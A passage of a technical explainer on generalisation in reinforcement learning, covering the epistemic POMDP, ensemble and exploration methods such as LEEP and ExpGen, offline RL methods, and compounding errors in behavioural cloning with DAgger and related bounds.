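| Always left | 1 or 0, depending on the environment | 1 or never succeeds |

Removing all randomness doesn't work either, because a policy that always goes left never reaches the reward if it is on the right. The agent needs randomness at the top, where the best choice differs between the two possible environments, but not further down. Once it is in the left half of the tree, turning right can't lead to a reward in either environment.

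The proposition assumes that randomness stays above some minimum everywhere. With an entropy bonus, the slip rate can vary, because the agent weighs the bonus against its other rewards and tends to act less randomly where mistakes lose more reward. With a small enough bonus, slips could become rare. At a slip rate of 1%, the agent could still succeed on up to 46% of attempts in the ten-decision tree, but only if it also went left about as often as right at the top. An entropy bonus gives the agent no information about where its knowledge runs out. The amount of randomness depends on the rewards and may not match the agent's uncertainty.

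Entropy regularisation does give the best memoryless policy in one special case, Proposition B.3, which Ghosh and colleagues take from earlier work by Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine. The agent trains on a simplified version of the guessing game for a single image, in which it guesses once and receives a reward $r_k$ for guess $k$. With an entropy bonus of standard size, the best policy for this task chooses guess $k$ with probability proportional to $e^{r_k}$. If the probability that guess $k$ is right is proportional to $e^{2r_k}$, this policy chooses each guess in proportion to the square root of its probability of being right. This is the square-root rule, the best memoryless policy for repeated guessing without discounting.

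For instance, if "shirt" is nine times as likely as "coat", the agent should guess "shirt" three times as often. It will do so if the reward for "shirt" is $\ln 3$ (about 1.1) higher than the reward for "coat". Entropy regularisation therefore gives the right amount of randomness if the rewards already encode the right beliefs, but a task designer would have to know those beliefs or choose the right rewards by chance.

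An experiment on Procgen's Maze game suggests that a general-purpose entropy bonus is not always enough. Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent on only 50 levels with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm, and included such a bonus. The agent's return on test levels fell during training, and it ended up doing worse than the random policy it started with. The propositions allow this kind of failure, although the experiment doesn't isolate its cause.

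### Which failures need more than one decision

Ghosh and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning needs new methods because of its sequential structure, but Propositions B.1 and B.2 don't depend on that structure. If the episode ends after one decision, always switching is still worse than random action in the first environment, and staying is still the best action in the second.

A supervised learner faces the same problem if some mistakes are worse than others, as in cost-sensitive classification. A doctor who is 99% sure that a patient can safely go home may still keep the patient in hospital if a mistake could be fatal. The usual remedy is to estimate the probability of each label and choose the answer with the lowest expected loss, which requires good estimates of uncertainty.

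The guessing game depends on repetition, since with only one guess it is ordinary classification. In the tree, slipping at every decision is harmful even in a single attempt, because the slips accumulate on the way down. Determinism is harmful only if the agent gets a second attempt. With one attempt, always going left would succeed half the time, the same as flipping a coin at the top.

Ghosh and colleagues name two sources of difficulty, "the sequential nature and non-uniform reward structure" of reinforcement learning. Only the sequential nature is specific to agents that act over time. It gives them a chance to learn from failure during the test, but also lets small, misplaced departures from a good policy add up.

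The paper's abstract has a stronger and a weaker version. In the first, from July 2021, Ghosh and colleagues wrote that supervised learning can generalise well without explicitly accounting for epistemic uncertainty, and that "this is not the case in RL". The conference paper has the same wording. In the abstract on Meta's research site, dated 3 December 2021, they wrote instead that handling uncertainty appropriately "can actually be essential in RL". The proofs support the weaker version, since they show that ignoring uncertainty is disastrous in some environments, but not how common such environments are.

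### How the idea differs from its relatives

The epistemic POMDP is closely related to several older ideas, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what unlimited training data would change.

| Problem | What the agent doesn't know | With unlimited training data | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary POMDP | Part of the current state | Still hidden | Return in each episode |
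| Bayes-adaptive MDP | Which MDP it is in | The belief settles on the real one | Often, reward over the whole course of learning |
| Epistemic POMDP | Which MDP, of those that fit the training data | The belief settles on the real one | Return in one test episode |
| Meta-reinforcement learning | Which task it has received | Each new task is still uncertain | Average return over tasks |

In an ordinary POMDP, an agent may be unable to see what is behind a door. Training in a million more buildings might improve its guesses, but wouldn't let it see through this door. In an epistemic POMDP, according to Jeong and colleagues, the partial observability comes entirely from the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in. More practice with maps would be enough for the zookeeper, even without better eyesight.

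Both kinds of ignorance can occur together. A robot might be unable to see how slippery the floor is and also not have learned how its wheels behave on slippery floors. More training would fix only the second problem.

The epistemic POMDP is most closely related to the Bayes-adaptive MDP, which Michael Duff developed in 2002 to model an agent that starts with a belief over possible MDPs and updates it as it acts. Ni and colleagues treat the two names as equivalent, while Jeong and colleagues call the epistemic POMDP an instance of the Bayes-adaptive MDP. They agree on the mathematics, in which the agent maximises its expected return over a belief about the environment. The two models differ mostly in how researchers use them.

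Work on Bayes-adaptive problems usually concerns an agent that learns while it acts, and often judges it by regret. Ma and Lee define regret as the total shortfall from optimal behaviour over all $T$ steps of learning,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(V^{*}(s_t) - V^{\pi_t}(s_t)\big),$$

where $V^{*}(s_t)$ is the return an optimal policy would expect from the current state and $V^{\pi_t}(s_t)$ is what the agent's current policy would get. An agent with a long life ahead can afford to explore thoroughly, because it will benefit for a long time from what it finds. An agent with a single test episode has less time to recover the cost. For this reason, Ghosh and colleagues expect methods that explore less and make more use of existing knowledge to do better in their setting than methods designed for good results in the long run.

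Meta-reinforcement learning is easy to confuse with the epistemic POMDP because both involve maximising average return over a range of MDPs. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. Ni and colleagues distinguish the two by where the range comes from. In meta-reinforcement learning, the designer specifies the range of tasks as part of the problem, so uncertainty about the next task is inherent. In an epistemic POMDP, there is one real MDP, and the range consists only of the MDPs that the agent hasn't been able to rule out.

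The zookeeper example can illustrate both. If the new zoos have no maps and the otters may be in any enclosure, the robot has to look for them every time, however many zoos it has trained in. This is a meta-reinforcement learning problem, and searching earns reward during training as well as in the test. If every zoo has a clear map but the robot has trained in too few zoos to learn to read every map, searching helps in the test but wastes time in the training zoos.

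This is why Ni and colleagues conclude that methods from meta-reinforcement learning don't solve an epistemic POMDP without modification. Some of the techniques do carry over. For example, computing the agent's exact belief is generally intractable, so Jeong and colleagues approximated it with a method from meta-reinforcement learning, which they adapted to a fixed dataset. But a meta-learner is given different tasks on which adapting helps. In an epistemic POMDP, the designer has to create that variety from the training data, by constructing several environments that all fit what the agent has seen but differ in other ways.

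## Agents that act on their uncertainty in new environments

Resampling the training levels is one way to get several plausible environments from a single set. Ghosh and colleagues do this in LEEP (linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP), the algorithm they proposed along with their framework. LEEP trains four policies, each on its own random selection of the training levels. Together they form an ensemble, a group of models whose disagreement serves as a sign of uncertainty.

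LEEP makes each selection by bootstrapping, which means drawing levels at random and putting each one back before the next draw. Some levels therefore come up several times and others never. With 200 levels and 200 draws, a selection contains about 127 different levels. Each selection stands in for one draw from the posterior, meaning one version of the whole game that the agent might be facing.

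### Four linked policies

On a new level, the agent acts on a combination of the four policies. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\max_i \pi_i(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \max_i \pi_i(a' \mid s)}.$$

Ghosh and colleagues call this rule "optimistic" because it keeps every action that at least one policy favours. Suppose three policies always turn left at a junction and the fourth always turns right. Averaging the policies would mean going left 75% of the time, but taking the maximum means going left only 50% of the time. Where all four agree, the combined policy does what they do. It has no memory, so it handles uncertainty by acting at random where the policies disagree, however often it returns to the junction.

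If the three-to-one split in the guessing game were the true odds, the expected number of wrong guesses would be 1 with either the average or the maximum. It would be 0.87 with the square-root rule, which would choose the likelier answer 63% of the time. The main reason to prefer the maximum is that it worked better in experiments.

During training, each policy $\pi_i$ learns with PPO to maximise its own return minus a penalty for departing from the combination:

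$$J_{M_i}(\pi_i) - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big].$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero if they are the same. The penalty matters most on levels that only some of the policies were trained on. For the other policies, such a level is much like a new one, so a memorised route is penalised if they can't reproduce it. A route that all four can work out from the picture incurs no penalty.

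The penalty comes from a lower bound. Let $\hat{J}_{\text{po}}(\pi)$ be the average return of the combined policy over $n$ sampled environments, and let $r_{\max}$ be the largest reward or loss possible in one step. Let $d_i$ measure how far the combined policy departs from policy $i$: it is the square root of the divergence between the two, averaged over the states that policy $i$ visits. Ghosh and colleagues prove that for memoryless policies

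$$\hat{J}_{\text{po}}(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ J_{M_i}(\pi_i) - c\, d_i \Big], \qquad \text{where } c = \frac{\sqrt{2}\, r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The bound is the average return of the separate policies, each in its own environment, minus a penalty for these departures. A single departure can reduce later reward by about $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and there are about $1/(1-\gamma)$ chances to depart in an episode, which is why $1-\gamma$ appears squared in $c$. Combining four policies that each perform very well in their own environment therefore doesn't guarantee a good policy, because it may be impossible for a single policy to imitate them all.

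According to a second result, training the policies jointly solves this problem. If they jointly maximise the right-hand side, with a large enough weight on the penalty, their combination is the best memoryless policy for the sampled environments. In the earlier example with two switches, one specialist always uses switch 1 and the other switch 2, and each earns 1 in its own environment. The combined policy picks a switch at random, so each specialist is at a distance of $\sqrt{\ln 2}$, or 0.83, from it. For a single decision, the smallest weight the theorem allows is 1.41, so the joint score is $1 - 1.41 \times 2 \times 0.83 = -1.35$. If both policies stay, the score is 0. Joint training therefore finds the right action, even though neither specialist would have taken it when trained alone.

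This theorem explains the form of LEEP but doesn't guarantee its results, because LEEP in practice is far from meeting the theorem's conditions. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards of at most 1 and four policies, the smallest weight the theorem allows would be over 3,500. Ghosh and colleagues tried weights from 0.01 to 10 on Maze and chose 1. They also dropped the square root.

The experiments compared LEEP with PPO plus an entropy bonus on four Procgen games in which earlier work had found large generalisation gaps, using 200 training levels and five random seeds per game. LEEP had clearly higher test returns on Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about the same on BigFish, where its results varied less between seeds. Its generalisation gap was smaller in all four games. LEEP's four policies together used the same number of steps as PPO's single policy, so the advantage didn't come from extra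 training.

In the run with only 50 Maze levels, where PPO ended up below a random policy, LEEP's test return did not decline.

Ghosh and colleagues then changed one part of LEEP at a time, on Maze and Heist:

- Without the penalty, the four policies still did better than PPO but worse than LEEP.
- With the average in place of the maximum, test returns were also lower.
- Distral, a method of similar structure for learning several tasks at once, sped up learning on the training levels but did not generalise as LEEP did.

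Later tests on all 16 Procgen games were less favourable to LEEP. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, whose own method comes next, ran it with its original code. LEEP's average test score was higher than PPO's on Maze, Heist and BigFish but lower on the other 13 games, sometimes only slightly. In the worst cases, LEEP barely learned to play. On the space shooter StarPilot, it scored 5.3 on the training levels, while PPO scored 29.0.

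### Exploring when the policies disagree

Random moves are a slow way to get out of trouble in a maze. An agent that steps forwards or backwards at random needs about 100 moves to leave a dead-end corridor ten cells long, where ten would do. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, therefore replaced the random moves with a policy trained to explore. Their algorithm, ExpGen, works as follows:

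1. Train ten memoryless policies with PPO to earn the game's reward, with no penalty linking them.
2. Train one more policy, with a memory, to visit as many different states as it can, whatever the game's reward.
3. On a new level, compare the actions of the ten policies at every step. If enough of them agree (six out of ten in Maze), take that action.
4. If not, follow the exploration policy for a short, random number of steps, then return to the ten.

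The number of steps is random to prevent a loop in which the exploration policy moves the agent one cell forward and the ten policies agree to move it back.

The exploration policy earns its own reward at each step,

$$r_I(s_t) = \log \big\| s_t - s_t^{k\text{-NN}} \big\|,$$

where $s_t$ is the current picture of the game, shrunk to 21 by 21 pixels, and $s_t^{k\text{-NN}}$ is the $k$-th most similar picture from earlier in the episode. Zisselman and colleagues used the second most similar. A place that looks unlike anything the agent has seen in the episode earns a high reward, and going back over old ground earns little. Reaching the goal would end the episode and with it the reward, so the policy learns to avoid the goal. On its own it is useless for winning.

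On Maze, where solving a level is worth 10 points, ExpGen scored 8.3 on test levels, a success rate of 83%. The previous best was LEEP's 66%. On Heist, where the agent has to collect keys and open locks in the right order, ExpGen reached 74%. The table gives average test scores over ten runs, after training on 200 levels. IDAAC, the best method on Procgen before ExpGen, trains the agent to ignore irrelevant features of the picture.

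| Game | PPO | IDAAC | LEEP | ExpGen | ExpGen built on IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Miner | 7.8 | 9.5 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 18.5 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

On Procgen's scale, trivial performance is 5 points on Maze and 3.5 on Heist. PPO scored barely above that level on Maze and below it on Heist.

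The exploration policy accounts for most of the improvement on Maze. When Zisselman and colleagues kept the ten policies but used random actions whenever they disagreed, the score fell from 8.2 to 6.2, slightly below LEEP's. Reducing the ensemble to four policies only lowered the score to 8.0. Adding a memory to an ordinary PPO agent didn't help, as it scored 5.4 with one and 5.6 without. This fits the earlier point that an agent which can solve its training levels from the picture gains nothing in training from using a memory.

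ExpGen needs far more training than the other methods, because its eleven networks take 25 million steps each, or 275 million in total. But training the other methods for longer would probably not have closed the gap, since IDAAC's test return on Maze and Jumper peaked at around 25 million steps and was no higher at 100 million.

Exploring doesn't help in every game. On BigFish, IDAAC scored three times as high as ExpGen on its own. Zisselman and colleagues also set the number of policies that must agree separately for each game, and for five games the best number was one. With only one policy there can be no disagreement, so the agent never explores.

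These scores are from 2023, and researchers still use the 200-level test. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) uses it, for example. But recent results are often hard to compare with the older ones. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports scores as multiples of PPO's, and *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Procgen's hard setting with 500 levels and only eight of the games.

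### Why exploring might generalise better than winning

ExpGen depends on the exploration policy working in mazes it has never seen, although it trained on the same 200 levels as the others. Zisselman and colleagues measured the generalisation gap as the share of the training return that is lost on new levels:

| Game | Gap when trained to explore | Gap when trained on the game's reward |
|---|---|---|
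| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

Across all 16 games, the exploration policy had the smaller gap in every game but Ninja.

The exact percentages deserve some caution. In a separate comparison of settings on Maze, the gap was 7.7% for the setting that ExpGen uses and between 12.7% and 19.7% for the others. The two columns also measure different quantities, lost exploration reward and lost game score. The exploration reward is the logarithm of a distance, so its percentage gap depends on the units of that distance. Switching to this policy instead of making random moves raised the success rate on new mazes by about 20 percentage points, which is stronger evidence.

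Zisselman and colleagues think that exploring is harder to memorise than going straight to the reward. In a training maze, only one route to the cheese earns the most reward, and a network can learn to produce that route whenever it recognises the maze. An exploring agent has to go everywhere, so its behaviour is more varied. Its behaviour also doesn't depend on where the cheese is, so the exploration policy contains no information about the rewards in the training levels. In learning theory, there is a limit to how badly a learner can overfit if it retains little information about its training data. Zisselman and colleagues leave a proof for this case as an open problem.

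Mazes also have a simple exploration rule that works in all of them, which is to keep a wall on the right-hand side. An agent can follow this rule using only the walls next to it, whereas the shortest route depends on the whole layout. Zisselman and colleagues wrote a program that follows the rule and compared their trained policy with it. With a memory, the policy earned over 90% as much exploration reward as the program in Maze. For Jumper and Miner, they instead counted the places that an agent might visit or dig out. The policy reached only about 60% of that total in Jumper and 80% in Miner, partly because the totals included places that no agent can reach.

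An agent can also overfit its exploration. When the same researchers hid the walls and the goal from an agent trained for reward, it learned to use its first moves to recognise which training maze it was in, which didn't help in new mazes.

### Learning from demonstrators who see less

If exploring generalises well, a demonstrator who has to explore might be better to copy than one who already knows the answer. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* using behavioural cloning, in which a policy learns by supervised learning to copy a demonstrator's actions. They hid part of the task from the human demonstrators but trained the policy on recordings that included the hidden part, so the policy learned to copy exploration even though it had the information the demonstrators lacked.

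Twenty volunteers played 200 levels each of the games Maze and Heist with the whole level visible, and again with only a small area around the player visible. In both games, policies cloned from the two kinds of play did about equally well on the training levels. On new levels, the policy cloned from play with the limited view improved as training went on, while the one cloned from play with the full view got slightly worse.

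Zisselman and colleagues also ran a smaller Maze experiment with 100 training levels to check whether longer demonstrations explained the difference. Blindfolded players averaged 52 steps per level, compared with 29 for players who could see the maze, so their recordings contained more data.

| Demonstrations | Episodes | Total steps | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full view | 2,000 | 57,166 | 3.35 |
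| Full view, extra episodes | 4,608 | 115,290 | 3.65 |
| Blindfolded | 2,000 | 103,238 | 6.37 |

Doubling the ordinary data made little difference. Zisselman and colleagues also cite an earlier policy that scored 4.46 and was cloned from a million steps of a trained PPO agent on 200 levels.

Their theorem gives a reason to expect this. Suppose the demonstrator performs $m$ tasks, $n$ times each, and let $I$ be the information about the task that the demonstrator uses in choosing actions. Leaving out constants, the average shortfall of the cloned policy from the best possible return is at most

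$$RH\left(\mathcal{E}_{\text{expert}} + \mathcal{E}_{\text{opt}} + \sqrt{\frac{I\,|A|\log(|A|/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{\log(|\Pi|\,m/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$. Here $R$ is the largest possible return, $H$ the horizon, $|A|$ the number of actions and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner can choose from. $\mathcal{E}_{\text{expert}}$ is how often the demonstrator departs from the best action, and $\mathcal{E}_{\text{opt}}$ is how often the clone fails to copy the recorded ones.

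More demonstrations of the same tasks shrink only the last term, which is consistent with the table, where extra episodes helped little. The third term depends on the ratio of $I$ to $m$, so cutting the demonstrator's information to a quarter halves that term, just as four times as many tasks would. But it may also increase $\mathcal{E}_{\text{expert}}$, since a demonstrator who can't see the hole or the maze will take some wrong actions. Zisselman and colleagues argue that this increase is often zero in tasks where only eventual success counts. The bound is an upper limit, so it shows that less information allows a better guarantee, but not that it always gives a better policy.

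They also tried the method on a real robot arm that inserts pegs into matching holes. The robot trained on two to five of the ten shapes. The blindfold was software that masked the hole in the live video, so the person steering the arm had to turn the peg until it went in. Blindfolded demonstrators turned the peg about a quarter of a full circle on average, compared with about a seventh for the others.

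In one experiment, the robot trained only on a square and a star, with 400 demonstrations for each kind of blindfold, so the plus and the ellipse were new to it. Some demonstrators saw video with random noise added instead of a mask.

| Blindfold | Demonstrators' success | Square | Star | Plus (new) | Ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Moderate noise | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
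| Strong noise | 95% | 92% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
| Very strong noise | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Mask over the hole | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

The mask raised success on the two new shapes from under a fifth of attempts to nearly all. It also helped on the familiar shapes, probably because a policy that keeps adjusting the peg can also correct small errors in vision and control. Too much noise spoiled the demonstrations, so a designer has to find a suitable mask for each task, and Zisselman and colleagues have no general method for this.

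The robot results need independent replication more than the game results do, because the researchers steered the arm themselves and knew what they hoped to find, whereas volunteers played the games. The theorem also assumes a finite set of actions, so it doesn't cover the robot's continuous movements.

### Learning from fixed records

In 2022, Ghosh and other colleagues applied the epistemic POMDP to offline reinforcement learning with a method called APE-V. According to Jeong and colleagues, APE-V represents the possible environments with an ensemble of value estimates and adapts the policy at test time.

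Reflect-then-Plan, Jeong and colleagues' own method, adds planning. A recurrent network uses the episode so far to form a belief about how the environment works. The planner samples several possible environments from this belief and simulates many action sequences in each, using an ordinary offline policy to generate sensible actions. It then averages the sequences, giving more weight to those with high predicted returns. As the episode continues, the agent updates its belief and plans again.

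Jeong and colleagues added this planner, Reflect-then-Plan, to policies from five offline algorithms on 15 simulated robot datasets. It raised scores by 11.6% on average, compared with 5.3% for LOOP, a planner that doesn't maintain such a belief. They also started the robots in states that the training data didn't cover. One walking policy's score dropped from its usual 109 to 65. LOOP raised it to 86, and Reflect-then-Plan raised it to 93. Reflect-then-Plan scored higher than LOOP in seven of nine such comparisons.

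Another test changed the environment itself, for example by disabling a joint or tilting the ground. The belief-based planner again performed better, by a factor of almost two on a steep slope but by only 2 to 3% on a gentle slope or with a disabled joint. The epistemic POMDP does not cover these cases, because it assumes that the true environment fits the training data.

Ni and colleagues built a method, NEUBAY, that follows the definition of the epistemic POMDP more literally. It trains 100 models of the environment on the recorded data. For each imagined episode, it picks one model at random, and an agent with a memory practises in that model until the episode ends. Keeping the model fixed gives the agent a reason to work out which model it is in. Earlier methods often switched models at every step, which made working this out pointless.

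Errors build up when a model predicts many steps ahead, so most earlier methods stop after a few steps and estimate the value of everything that would follow. These estimates tend to be too high for unfamiliar actions, and a method that doesn't penalise uncertainty has little protection against this. NEUBAY instead continues until the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the record, often for 64 to 512 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimate at the end has a weight of 95% after five steps but only 8% after 256. When Ni and colleagues used a stricter stopping rule that cut episodes short, the average score on 12 locomotion datasets fell from 80 to 23.

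NEUBAY achieved the best average score yet on 7 of 33 datasets, though only three of these improvements were statistically significant. A more cautious method scored higher overall on each of the four benchmarks. NEUBAY was slightly behind on the main locomotion benchmark (80.1 against 83.6) and far behind on mazes for a simulated four-legged robot (28.8 against 64.9). Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings per dataset by performance in the real environment, a common practice that is impossible for someone who has only recorded data.

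Their further tests show how much the ensemble and the memory contribute. The last two rows leave out tasks on which the method scored zero.

| Datasets | Full method (100 models) | 20 models | 5 models | 100 models, agent without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 71.6 | 65.9 | 75.8 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 60.3 | 59.8 | 66.8 |
| Robot hand | 42.2 | 30.0 | 32.6 | 36.4 |
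| Mazes | 43.2 | 33.2 | 28.8 | 1.3 |

In theory, the best policy generally needs a memory, and in the mazes almost nothing worked without one. On one of the locomotion benchmarks, however, the agent did slightly better without it. In those tasks the models may have agreed so closely that the agent had little to find out, or the memory may have been hard to train.

### Expensive, overconfident and sometimes dangerous

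Good estimates of uncertainty take a lot of computation. Ghosh and colleagues used one graphics processor for each of LEEP's four policies and could not add more policies without slowing training considerably. They call the result a "crude approximation" of the epistemic POMDP. NEUBAY can use 100 models because they predict a robot's joint positions and speeds, which are much simpler than pictures. ExpGen has to run ten networks at every step of the test.

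A larger ensemble doesn't help if all its members make the same mistake. Resampling the training levels can't add levels that the agent has never seen. If the cheese were in the top right corner of every training maze, it would be there in every resample too, and all the policies might head for that corner even in a maze where the cheese is somewhere else. An agent that explores only when its policies disagree would then not explore. ExpGen still fails on 17% of new mazes, but its published scores don't separate confident mistakes from exploration that ran out of time.

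Maze is also unusually safe to explore. A wrong turn only wastes time, and the game allows 500 steps for a level that people who can see the whole maze finish in about 29. In other tasks, a wrong action may be impossible to undo. Suppose an agent's best guess succeeds 75% of the time, while 30 steps of exploration would raise its chance of success to 95%. If each of those steps has a 1% risk of ending in disaster, the agent has only a 74% chance of surviving all 30 and a 70% chance of succeeding overall, so it should go with its best guess.

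For such cases, Zisselman and colleagues suggest adding a second ensemble to ExpGen that estimates how much worse each action is than the alternatives, so that the agent can rule out any action that every member of this ensemble predicts will be bad. They have not tested this. It would fail for a danger that never appeared in training, since the ensemble would have no training data showing that the action is bad.

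Ni and colleagues did test a form of caution, subtracting a penalty from imagined rewards wherever the models disagreed. On one dataset for a hopping robot, this raised the score from 54 to 106, but in the mazes, even the smallest penalty they tried cut the average from 43 to 5. The best size of penalty varied from task to task, and they found it by trying several values in the real environment, which a designer can't do when a mistake there would be a disaster.

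## Errors and false correlations that arise because the agent makes its own data

An ensemble or a planner can help an agent in an unfamiliar environment. But an agent can also fail in the environment it trained in, because the states it encounters there depend on its actions.

Let $d_\pi(s)$ be the share of its steps that an agent with policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$. Let $c_\pi(s)$ be the average cost of the action it takes there, where a cost is a reward with the sign reversed. Its expected total cost over an episode of $H$ steps is

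$$H\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\big[c_\pi(s)\big].$$

A shopper's choice of classifier doesn't change the fruit at the mango stall, but changing an agent's policy changes the distribution of states it visits. A policy that steers a car well rarely takes it to the edge of the road, but a slightly worse policy often does and therefore has to be able to steer correctly from there.

Ordinary distribution shift has an outside cause, such as a stallholder who changes supplier. The shopper can taste some of the new fruit, and the new supply stays the same while the classifier improves. When the policy itself causes the shift, there is no fixed new distribution to sample. Retraining a driving policy on pictures of the road's edge changes how it drives, and so which pictures it encounters next.

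### How copying errors compound

Behavioural cloning, which trains a program to copy an expert, shows the problem. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a kart-racing video game in which a program learns to predict a person's steering angle from the picture on the screen. The program predicts almost as well on held-out pictures as on its training pictures, so it generalises by the usual supervised test. But when it drives, it falls off the track three or four times a lap, and no amount of extra data from the person's driving fixes this.

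The person's laps contain hardly any pictures from the edge of the track. A small error takes the program nearer the edge, where it gets pictures that are rare in its data, so it steers even worse.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on this effect that grows with the square of the horizon. In outline, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step:

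1. In the states that the expert visits, the learner chooses a different action with probability $\epsilon$.
2. Over $H$ steps, the probability of at least one difference is at most $H\epsilon$.
3. Until the first difference, the learner stays on the expert's path and pays nothing extra.
4. After it, the learner may pay up to 1 at every step, or $H$ in all.

Multiplying the probability by the worst cost gives

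$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; H\epsilon \times H = H^2\epsilon.$$

For 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 100. If errors merely added up, the cost would be 1. The maximum possible cost of a 100-step episode is 100, so the bound rules nothing out at these values.

To see the damage more clearly, suppose the car leaves the road at its first error, never gets back, and receives a penalty of 1 for every step from then on.

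| Steps | Error rate | Cost if errors merely add | Cost if the car never gets back | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 37 | 100 |

At an error rate of 1%, making the drive ten times as long makes the total error about 70 times as large. Errors can build up even if the learner doesn't get stuck permanently. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a predictor takes its own previous output as its next input. By the formula they give, an error rate of 1% leads to about 29 mistakes in a sequence of 100.

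### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is the remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed. It gets the expert's advice on the states that the learner itself reaches:

1. Record the expert driving and train a policy to copy the recording.
2. Let this policy drive. At every step, the expert gives the steering angle they would have chosen, but the policy stays in control.
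3. Add these pictures and angles to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on the whole collection.
4. Repeat, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

If the policy drifts towards the edge, the next round of data shows how the expert would steer back.

The guarantee depends on how much one wrong action costs if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Call the largest such cost $u$. Now imagine handing control from the expert to the learner one step at a time. Each extra step under the learner's control adds at most $u$ times the probability of an error at that step. If $\epsilon$ is the error rate on the learner's own states, the total is

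$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; u H \epsilon.$$

With $u = 1$, 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 1. If a mistake takes five steps to correct, at a cost of 1 each, the bound is 5. If the car goes over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $H$, and the bound can reach 100 again. DAgger's bound therefore grows linearly with the number of steps only where an expert could recover from the learner's mistakes.

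The full theorem adds a constant and requires a number of training rounds roughly proportional to $uH$. It also requires some policy in the learner's family to do well on all the states gathered so far. If none can, asking the expert more questions won't lower $\epsilon$. The theorem covers learners such as linear predictors. Bagnell notes that there is no equivalent theorem for many other learners, although the method often works for them in practice.

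After 15 rounds of one lap each on the kart track, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off. Ross and colleagues also tested it on *Super Mario Bros.*, with a planning program as the expert. The expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a policy that only copied it had no examples of standing right next to one and often got stuck there. With DAgger, the policy reached these situations in later rounds and learned to get out of them.

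DAgger helped less in a handwriting test, where the program read words letter by letter and used its previous answer as a clue to the next letter. Plain training got 83.6% of letters right and DAgger got 85.5%. Most of the program's input was the image of the next letter, so its own answers affected only a small part of that input.

### When plain copying is enough

DAgger needs an expert who can answer questions throughout training, which is often expensive or impossible. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain copying can often do without one. Their version of behavioural cloning minimises the logarithmic loss,

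$$\sum_{\text{demonstrations}}\;\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log\frac{1}{\pi(a_h \mid s_h)},$$

which is large when the policy gives a low probability to an action the expert took. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the policy with the lowest loss is the one that makes the complete demonstrations most likely.

Their proof looks at whole episodes in the same way. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once in an episode. Until they disagree they are on the same path, so $\rho$ is the same whichever of them is driving. If $R$ is the largest possible return, the learner's shortfall is at most $R\rho$. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, $n$ demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, this leads to

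$$\text{shortfall} \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The horizon doesn't appear. With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, about 14,000 demonstrations guarantee a shortfall of at most 1% of $R$, whether each demonstration has ten steps or ten thousand. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then $R = H$ and the shortfall can grow with the horizon, but only linearly.

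This doesn't contradict the quadratic bound, which takes the error rate per step as given. If errors occur independently in 1% of steps, a learner departs from the expert in 63% of 100-step episodes. Reducing that to 1% of episodes requires an error rate of about 0.01% per step. Foster and colleagues show that making departures this rare doesn't necessarily take more demonstrations when episodes are longer.

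They also prove that no method, even one that can question the expert, improves on this linear growth for every family of policies. DAgger still helps in particular cases. If the expert's first move is very hard to copy but any mistake is easy to correct at the next step, a learner that can question the expert can learn the correction instead of the first move.

The result has three conditions that matter in practice. One of the candidate policies must match the expert exactly. The learner must use the same network at every step, because with a separate policy for each step, there is much more to learn in a longer episode. And the expert must be deterministic, because with a random expert and rewards at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the horizon.

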